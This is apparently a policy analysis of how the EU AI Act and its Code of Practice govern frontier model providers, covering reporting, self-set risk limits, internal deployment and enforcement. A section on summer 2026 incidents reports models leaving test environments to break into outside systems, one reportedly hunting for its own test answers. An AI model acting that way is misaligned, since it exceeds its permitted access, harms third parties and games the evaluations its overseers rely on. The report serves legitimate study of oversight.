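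The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, any available reports by the outside evaluators, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. Only national security law can justify redactions. The developer generally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

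The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm it caused. The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
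| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines come from the Code, not Article 55. If Meta had a model with systemic risk and someone used it to disrupt a power grid, Meta would have to report this without undue delay, but it has not committed to doing so within two days.

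### Limits that companies set for themselves

The Code is open to criticism because it lets companies choose their own limits. A competitor could run the same ten-network test, set its limit at eight and release a model that the first developer would hold back. Both could comply with the chapter, provided each could justify its limit.

Companies' published safety frameworks suggest that leaving so much to providers is a weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used unmeasurable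 terms such as "severe", and several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its promises. Most reserved the right to decide later whether to take major steps such as pausing development.

The study covers published commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than what a company does, and it mainly checks whether a commitment exists. It does not measure compliance with the Code. The scoring also involves judgment, and nuclear power is a demanding benchmark for such a young industry.

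On paper, the Code addresses several weaknesses the study found. Signatories must have measurable tiers and explain every change to a framework in a changelog, which makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly. They can partly satisfy the chapter's rules on responsibility by assigning risk oversight to an executive who does not also run research or products. In the study, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. However, these provisions do not specify where a company must set the limit.

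Defenders of the Code can reply that a fixed limit would soon be out of date. The Act's own 10^25 FLOP threshold is already becoming outdated, and a list of forbidden test scores would probably age even faster. The Code instead requires frameworks and tests to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that providers currently accept. The requirement should therefore become stricter as methods improve. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could shape expectations elsewhere.

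How much this helps depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "state of the art". Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most of the frameworks in the study would fail if the office expected that much, but the phrase would change little if the office accepted normal industry practice.

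The office is well placed to challenge the limits that companies set. It receives each signatory's full framework and can compare different companies' limits for the same risk, which outsiders often cannot do. It can reject a company's justification, since signing the Code does not settle whether the company has complied with the Act, and the Commission can support the challenge with requests for information and fines. But without a common limit, the office has to argue each case separately, and a company that disagrees will know far more about its own model than the officials do.

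### Exceptions to outside evaluation

A developer can skip outside evaluation before release if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must not expect the new model to cause harm in any materially different way, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also not score meaningfully higher on quick benchmark tests.

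Relying on a model's similarity to a reference model is sensible when the new model is a smaller, cheaper version of one that outsiders have already examined. It is riskier when the reference model has had less scrutiny. Any model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the full process, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Benchmarks can also mislead, because two models that score close to the maximum will look alike even if one is much more capable. The developer decides whether the models are similar and justifies this in its report, so the AI Office may be the first outsider to check.

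The other exception lets a developer go ahead without an outside test if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Without this exception, a small number of evaluators could block every release, but evaluators are most likely to be scarce for new kinds of risk, where independent testing would be most useful.

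In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, 62 to 87 percent agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, depending on the type of risk. Agreement was higher for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, at 70 to 91 percent. The survey recorded opinions about measures that companies had barely tried, so it is weak evidence of how well the measures work.

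*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should test a company's models and also use confidential information to examine its practices and check its claims about safety and security. The Code requires little of this. A signatory needs regular outside reviews of its security only if its own expertise is inadequate, and outside checks on its risk management only "as appropriate". An evaluator could therefore confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests without learning whether managers had ignored the company's own rules.

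### Release without approval

The Act does not require developers to get authorization before releasing a general-purpose model, even one of the most capable, as companies must before selling a new medicine in the EU. The Model Report is due by the day of release, and the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to read it. The office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must then send an interim report without delay, with the reasons for releasing the model but not the full test results.

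If the model came out on Monday, 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive on 22 March. By then, thousands of companies might be using the model. If its parameters could be downloaded, withdrawing it would achieve little because copies would remain in circulation.

A license would give officials time to object before any harm occurred. But they would have to judge models whose risks even the developers struggle to measure, and a slow decision could keep a useful model off the market for months. The Code makes the developer responsible for that judgment and requires a written defense of it. This works best when the AI Office already knows the developer's framework and can raise doubts before the release date, and worst when the developer tells the office nothing until the last moment. A company that has not signed the Code has not committed to sending a framework or a Model Report at all.

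### What the public can learn

Only the provider and the authorities see most of these documents. Signatories publish shortened versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive details, and they need not publish a report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* concludes that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers, although it found signs that the Code was already affecting what they disclosed. One of the index's leaders helped write the Code.

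A comparison of signatories with other developers suggests the same. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, covered 39 models, 18 of them from four signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories were more open overall, but almost entirely because they disclosed more about how customers may use and deploy their models. They were no more open about training data or computing costs. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the Code, because these signatories mostly sell access to their models and need clear terms of use anyway, while the other group includes more developers that release their parameters.

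The training summary is therefore the main document that every provider must publish. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for such summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although many large providers had released updated models since the duty began. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

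The researchers found four published summaries and also assessed a similar document from Microsoft. They applied up to 242 checks to each document, giving full, half or no credit and weighting important questions more heavily. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
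|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 left out whole sections and answered one question about data by stating that the company follows the law on personal information. But Microsoft had not labeled the document as the summary that the Act requires, and the company has until August 2027 to publish that summary because Phi-4 came out before August 2025.

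The high scores show that providers can fill in the AI Office's template well, but the template itself may reveal little. Bria AI, which trained its model only on licensed data, earned a top grade for usefulness partly because the template asks for little detail about such data. The template also relies on free-text answers, which the researchers found hard to compare, and the summaries are not collected in one place. The researchers recommend more structured questions and a single public portal.

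### The cost to smaller firms

Stricter rules would be harder on small companies, which cannot spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions of euros in sales. The Code makes some allowance for this by letting smaller signatories submit less detailed Model Reports, put a single board member in charge of overseeing risk, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

This argument is stronger for the duties in Article 53, which cover models that a small team can afford to train, than for those in Article 55. A company that can spend tens of millions of euros on one training run can usually also pay for a month of outside testing. Even for Article 53, the evidence is mixed. Among the providers that Blankvoort and colleagues found had published a summary, three were small organizations that put special emphasis on data transparency, so cost probably doesn't explain why the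 largest companies had not published one by then. Those companies may have had more to lose from disclosure, since a clear account of their training data could help authors and publishers sue them.

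## Models in development, testing and internal use

The AI Act's duties for model providers normally begin when a company places a model on the EU market, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI had kept one of the models involved entirely in-house. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a case. The Act fairly clearly exempts experiments and tests done before a model is in use, but it is much less clear about unreleased models that a company's own staff already use for their work.

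### Research, testing and internal deployment

A company can do three different things with a model it has not released:

- Research and development means planning the model, training it and improving it after the main training run.
- Pre-market testing means measuring what the trained model can do, and whether its safeguards work, before release.
- Internal deployment means putting the model to use inside the company. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines it as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it.

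A company may later release a model it has deployed internally, or keep it in-house permanently. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 six months before the public did. A model can also be in testing and in use at the same time, if one team studies its weaknesses while another writes code with it.

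Pistillo is particularly concerned about models that help to design and train their successors. A company has often not yet released its most capable model, so outsiders may know nothing about it while it helps to build the next one. OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But no article of the Act states whether the law covers internal deployment.

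### The argument that unreleased models are exempt

The case for an exemption has six premises, five from the Act's articles and one inferred from them:

1. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or "put them into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.
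2. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the EU market. That means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
3. A company that keeps a model for its own staff has not supplied it to the market. This premise is an inference, since no article states it.
4. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Legally, such a model is not a general-purpose AI model at all.
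5. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service.
6. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company has specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

If all six premises hold, a company has no duties under the Act's chapter on models while it trains, tests or uses a model in-house. The best evidence for this reading is in Article 2(1), where lawmakers applied a term that covers a company's own use to systems but not to models. The reading also fits the type of law, because Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as "product legislation" to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, and product laws usually begin to apply at a sale or first use. The reading is also practical, since developers train many experimental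 models that they soon discard, and few of those warrant a file at the AI Office.

The exemption for testing in Article 2(8) still requires developers to follow other EU law while they test. The original 2024 wording, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. A planned trial of a system in a working hospital would therefore not be exempt. It is doubtful whether a test would also lose the exemption if the developer meant to keep it isolated but it reached the outside world by accident.

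### Recital 97 and a company's own use

The opposing argument starts from recital 97, a paragraph in the AI Act's preamble, which explains the Act's articles. Under this recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

Pistillo argues that a model on its own is of little use to a company's staff. To write software or run experiments, it needs an interface, access to the company's code and permission to use computers, which make it part of an AI system. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a company that gives its staff such a system in the EU has put it into service, and under recital 97 the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

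Suppose an American developer gives engineers in its Paris office a coding assistant that runs on an unreleased model. On Pistillo's reading, the developer is already the provider of a general-purpose model under the Act. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, it must also assess and reduce systemic risk, even before releasing the model. If only the engineers in California use the assistant, the argument is weaker, because nobody has put the system into service in the EU. The Act might still apply under Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers of systems whose output is used in the EU, because the Paris office might use the assistant's research results. Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear how the authorities will interpret "in the Union". A developer might therefore avoid the Act by keeping its newest model, and the model's results, away from its European staff.

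Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. A model that only summarizes meeting notes would probably be exempt. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next product is a harder case, because the company could argue that its engineers would manage without it. The exception would serve little purpose if the Act never covered internal use, which suggests that lawmakers expected it to cover some.

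Pistillo suggests a second way to reach the same result, by interpreting "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. The Commission's guidelines partly support this reading, because their examples of placing on the market include a model used for "internal processes". But Pistillo doubts that the broad reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

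The main weakness of the recital 97 argument is that recitals are not binding by themselves. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital can clarify an article but not override it. Pistillo relies on that rule to reject a generous reading of a different recital on scientific research. Defenders of the exemption can use the same rule against recital 97, since Article 2(1) does not mention putting models into service. Supporters of the recital 97 argument would probably reply that the recital only clarifies when a model counts as supplied, which the articles leave open. That reply is reasonable, but no court has accepted it.

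Pistillo also argues that if the Act covers internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a company could have more duties for a modest in-house tool than for its most powerful unreleased model. This would be odd in a law concerned with large-scale risk. But lawmakers sometimes leave such gaps, so the argument is better evidence that the Act should cover these models than that it already does.

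### Duties across a model's life cycle

The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risk from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement, and it relies mainly on this duty. The law firm Freshfields traces the duty to recitals 114 and 115, which call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the life cycle. The Code of Practice goes further by allowing its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

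This settles what a provider must do for a model the Act covers, but not which models the Act covers. Pistillo warns against confusing the two questions. The guidelines require documentation for "each model placed on the market", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

If a company starts a model's main training run in January and releases the model in September, the duties apply retroactively from January, so a serious failure to assess risk in June could breach the Act. If the company instead cancels the release in August, a defender of the exemption would say that the duties never applied. On that view, nobody could have known in June whether the duties applied.

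Companies must notify the Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold, and this duty can apply before training begins. The Commission can cite it as evidence that some obligations apply before release, since the duty would make little sense if the law covered no model until then. But the duty does not show that these obligations extend to a model the company never intends to release. The Code's timetable does not show this either, because the deadline for the Model Report depends on the release date, and a model kept in-house might never have a release date.

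The life-cycle rule also covers private versions of released models, which may matter more in practice. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider develops from the same large pre-training run is part of the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. If a company sells a model in the EU and then trains a private version to be better at finding security flaws, that version is, in the Commission's view, part of the model already on the market, and the company cannot treat it as new and unreleased. A model from a new training run counts as a separate model, even if it is just as dangerous.

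A Commission official has described another way the Act could come to apply to a model in testing, according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a report by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but said the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

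The official's rule is hard to find in the text of the Act. Article 2(1) depends on someone supplying a model or system, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The rule would also start the duties only once the harm had begun, too late for the risk assessment that might have prevented it.

### What counts as scientific research

Article 2(6) can exempt a model even after staff have started using it. If building better AI counts as scientific research, the exemption could cover models that a company uses to design new ones.

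Pistillo reads the article narrowly. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that the company must have built the model only for research and must use it for nothing else, which rules out a general assistant that researchers happen to use. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting model or system is put into service or placed on the market.

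Since the Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product and can take place in a pilot plant or at full production scale. By analogy, scientific research would include deliberately training a small model to deceive so that researchers can study deception safely, or training a model to help researchers understand how neural networks work internally. It would not include work on a training method that fixes flaws in a company's current products.

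Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scale is a poor test of whether research is scientific, since huge projects such as CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, are scientific too. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also an imperfect test, because a discovery about how models learn may shape a commercial product a year later. Even so, a company would struggle to show that a model it uses to build its next product has science as its only purpose.

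### Which premises are in dispute

For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. Nobody seriously disputes this, but there is disagreement about what counts as placing on the market and how far the exemptions extend.

| Premise of the exemption | Who disputes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use does not place a model on the market | Pistillo | Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once it is part of a system in service |
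| Duties begin only at release | European Commission | Risk duties cover the whole life cycle, from the main training run |
| Pre-market testing stays exempt whatever happens | A Commission official | The Act applies if the model leaves the test and affects the EU market |
| Using a model to develop better AI is scientific research | Pistillo | The exemption requires a "sole" purpose, and much AI research serves products |

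Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume an in-house model is outside the Act. Gori told Soares that experts have not yet agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing. California avoids much of this dispute because its frontier AI law, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

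### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that the agent was looking for the answers to its own test. The Next Web identified one of the two models as Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. But OpenAI's later technical report, which Andrš quotes, attributed the broadest confirmed role in the incident to an "internal-only research model".

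On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests of hacking ability, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Anthropic found the incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 tests. The models should have had no access to real systems. Anthropic said that the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, and that Claude had never tried to escape. One of the three models, Mythos 5, was already available to a limited number of partners.

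There were other such cases. Soares reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. In May, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the report that the Act required on the May incident. The Commission therefore appears to believe that the duty to report serious incidents can apply to an accident during testing.

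### How the two readings apply

The exemptions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) apply only before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, neither one exempts Sol, even on the strict reading and even though both incidents happened during tests. OpenAI would then have had to assess the model's risks throughout its life, including the risk that it might break out of a test.

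The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5 if any of Anthropic's partners could use it in the EU. Supplying a model to a few business customers can be enough for the Act to apply, even without a public launch. If all the partners were outside the EU and none offered the model to anyone there, Anthropic would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

OpenAI's internal research model is the difficult case. On the strict reading, it is exempt unless OpenAI developed it from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market. Its exemption could therefore depend on a technical detail of its training that has little to do with the harm.

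Under Pistillo's reading, the Act does not automatically cover the research model either, because he accepts that Article 2(8) exempts testing before any deployment, internal or external. The exemption would probably hold if OpenAI had only tested the model, but it had ended if staff in the EU were already using the model for ordinary work, because OpenAI had then put a system into service. The Commission would therefore need to know who was using the model, where and for what, as well as what happened during the test.

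Without those facts, only the Commission official's reading clearly covers the research model, because the model left the test and affected an outside company. Even that reading applies only if the model affected the EU market.

Even if the Act applies, some remedies may not be useful. Taking a model off the EU market, for example, achieves little if the model was never there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say that it had shut the model down and was using another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such safeguards would also cover later tests. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, staff and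 technical expertise. Yet the powers he listed were for restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves unclear what the Office could do about a model that was never placed there.

### The Commission's response

Officials said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). The AI Office did not yet have the power to fine model providers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the OpenAI intrusion came days before that power took effect, Soares reported.

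The Commission sent general information requests to providers in August and took a more formal step in the autumn. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information. Bloomberg later reported that the Commission had asked for more details of the breaches and whether they had affected any organizations based in the EU. Whether they had matters legally as well as politically, because the official's theory requires an effect on the EU market.

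Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in Dublin that day that the Office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. She had told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether providers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission can ask a company about its containment without first proving that a particular escaped model was on the market, since the answer also concerns the models the company sells.

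On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the proceedings as still in preparation.

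Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. This theory is easier to defend than the claim that an escape itself brings a model under the Act. If the model was already on the EU market, the Commission could argue that the provider failed to foresee and reduce a risk it was legally responsible for, but if OpenAI used the model only in-house, the Commission would first have to show that the provider had that responsibility.

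## How the AI Act is enforced against model providers

The Commission's formal powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, it was known to have used only the mildest of them, the request for information. The powers are legally strong, but their main weakness is that the AI Office has few people to check whether a company's answers are true and is still building the facilities to test models itself.

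### From dialogue to withdrawal

The AI Office starts with informal technical compliance dialogues. It held these for a year before it had any formal powers, and the European Commission expects them to continue or intensify. For example, a provider might report that its model broke into only two of ten simulated company networks, and the Office might suspect that the testers did not try very hard. If talks do not settle the matter, the Commission can send a formal request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

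If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. This panel of 60 independent experts had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can warn the Commission about a model and ask it to obtain information from the provider, but the Commission decides whether to act.

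*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request a model's parameters and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. They can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logs of their work, so that the company can't learn which tests they ran.

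Some businesses objected to these powers when the Commission published a draft in March 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, considered employee-level access an inconsistent standard because it would vary between companies. The association also wanted a way to contest the terms before complying. The final regulation keeps employee-level access and has no such procedure, but it requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's aims.

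If the Office's own test shows the model breaking into six networks, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk. *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, allows this order only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A separate provision lets the Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. Read literally, these provisions don't let the Commission order a provider to run better tests or protect its parameters merely because Article 55 requires it. The Commission must evaluate the model first, so a shortage of testers also limits its legal options. It can still fine the provider for breaching Article 55.

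The same article lets the Commission restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it from those who already have it. It does not make these harsher measures depend on an evaluation, although EU law would require them to be proportionate. During a structured dialogue, the provider can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

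In an emergency, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must find at first sight that a provider has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These measures include keeping the model off the market, which is the closest the EU comes to a power to stop a release. Officials can use this power only if they learn of the danger in time.

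### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for a fine: breaching the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring an order, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same limit applies to all four grounds:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

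The fixed amount of €15 million applies when turnover is below €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03), and 3% of turnover applies when it is above.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €30 million | €0.9 million | €15 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

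Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1 percent or €7.5 million for failing to supply information or access, but the current Article 101 contains no such limit. A company therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding a breach instead of admitting it.

The maximum fine is larger for small companies in proportion to their turnover. A firm with €30 million in turnover could in theory be fined half its annual turnover, while a very large company could be fined at most 3 percent. In practice the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and what commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The 3 percent maximum is lower than the 6 percent allowed under the EU's main law on online platforms and the 4 percent allowed under its main data protection law. Still, Christoph calculates that 3 percent of the turnover of Alphabet,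 Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

Because a one-off fine may not make a company comply quickly, regulators often use periodic penalty payments, which grow until the company complies. Article 101 mentions these payments only briefly and sets no amount for them. As *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains, the Digital Omnibus gave the Commission an explicit power to impose them for some AI systems. The Commission's power to impose them is therefore clearer for a chatbot than for the model inside it.

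### The provider's defense and the time limits

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the March draft. The provider may submit up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The provider can see the Commission's evidence only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted evidence, but are not allowed to share it with the company. This protects a rival's test results or source code, but the provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may be unable to examine some of the evidence against their company.

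The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. If the breach ended on 1 March 2027, the period would normally run until March 2032. A request for information in March 2030 would restart it, and it would then run until March 2035. However often the Commission restarts the period, it ends ten years after the breach ended, in March 2037, not counting time the case spends before the Court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and the Commission can restart that period too.

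These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On 12 October, the Commission published a separate draft for AI systems under its direct supervision, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model. Rijo reports that the draft has the same ten-year limit and also gives companies access to files only through outside advisers. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the draft rules by the end of the year.

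### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. A legal article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Commissioner Virkkunen said in an interview published on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Her LinkedIn post about enforcement the following weekend may explain the later date.

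The Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which carried the interview, it asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model and how they protect the infrastructure it runs on. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some.

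More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some may have had a good reason, since providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies.

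Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company can legally ignore a simple request about an AI system that the Office directly supervises. Under Article 91, however, a model provider "shall supply" the information, with no exception for simple requests. Euractiv nevertheless reports that the Commission would send a second request before a company that didn't respond risked a fine. A provider may therefore have some time to delay.

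In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That is not unusually slow. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of August 2023, when the main duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began for the largest platforms. None of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. But the team enforcing that law was larger and had experience from competition cases, and the products it supervised changed more slowly than AI models do.

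### Can the AI Office check the answers?

Anyone can check whether a company has published a training summary. It is much harder to find out whether the summary leaves out a dataset, whether the company reported its training compute accurately, or whether its testers found everything a model can do.

The New York Times put the Office's AI safety team at about 40 people in September 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the current safety team, though the comparison is rough because other teams at the Office may also work on models. Forkast (2026) reports that the Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including lawyers and technology specialists, with a deadline of 8 September. But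 the Office also has new work, because the Omnibus made it responsible for many AI systems as well as models.

The Office can buy some of the expertise. It planned a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for outside help with assessing models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. This is less than the tens of millions of euros a developer spends training a single model at the systemic-risk threshold. The Office can also appoint independent experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the past 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may reduce the number of qualified evaluators, which Christoph already considers small.

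The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Officials could use them to repeat the ten-network test and count the networks the model breaks into. But no test of a finished model can show exactly how much compute went into training it, whether a thief could copy its parameters from the company's servers, or whether managers ignored a warning from staff.

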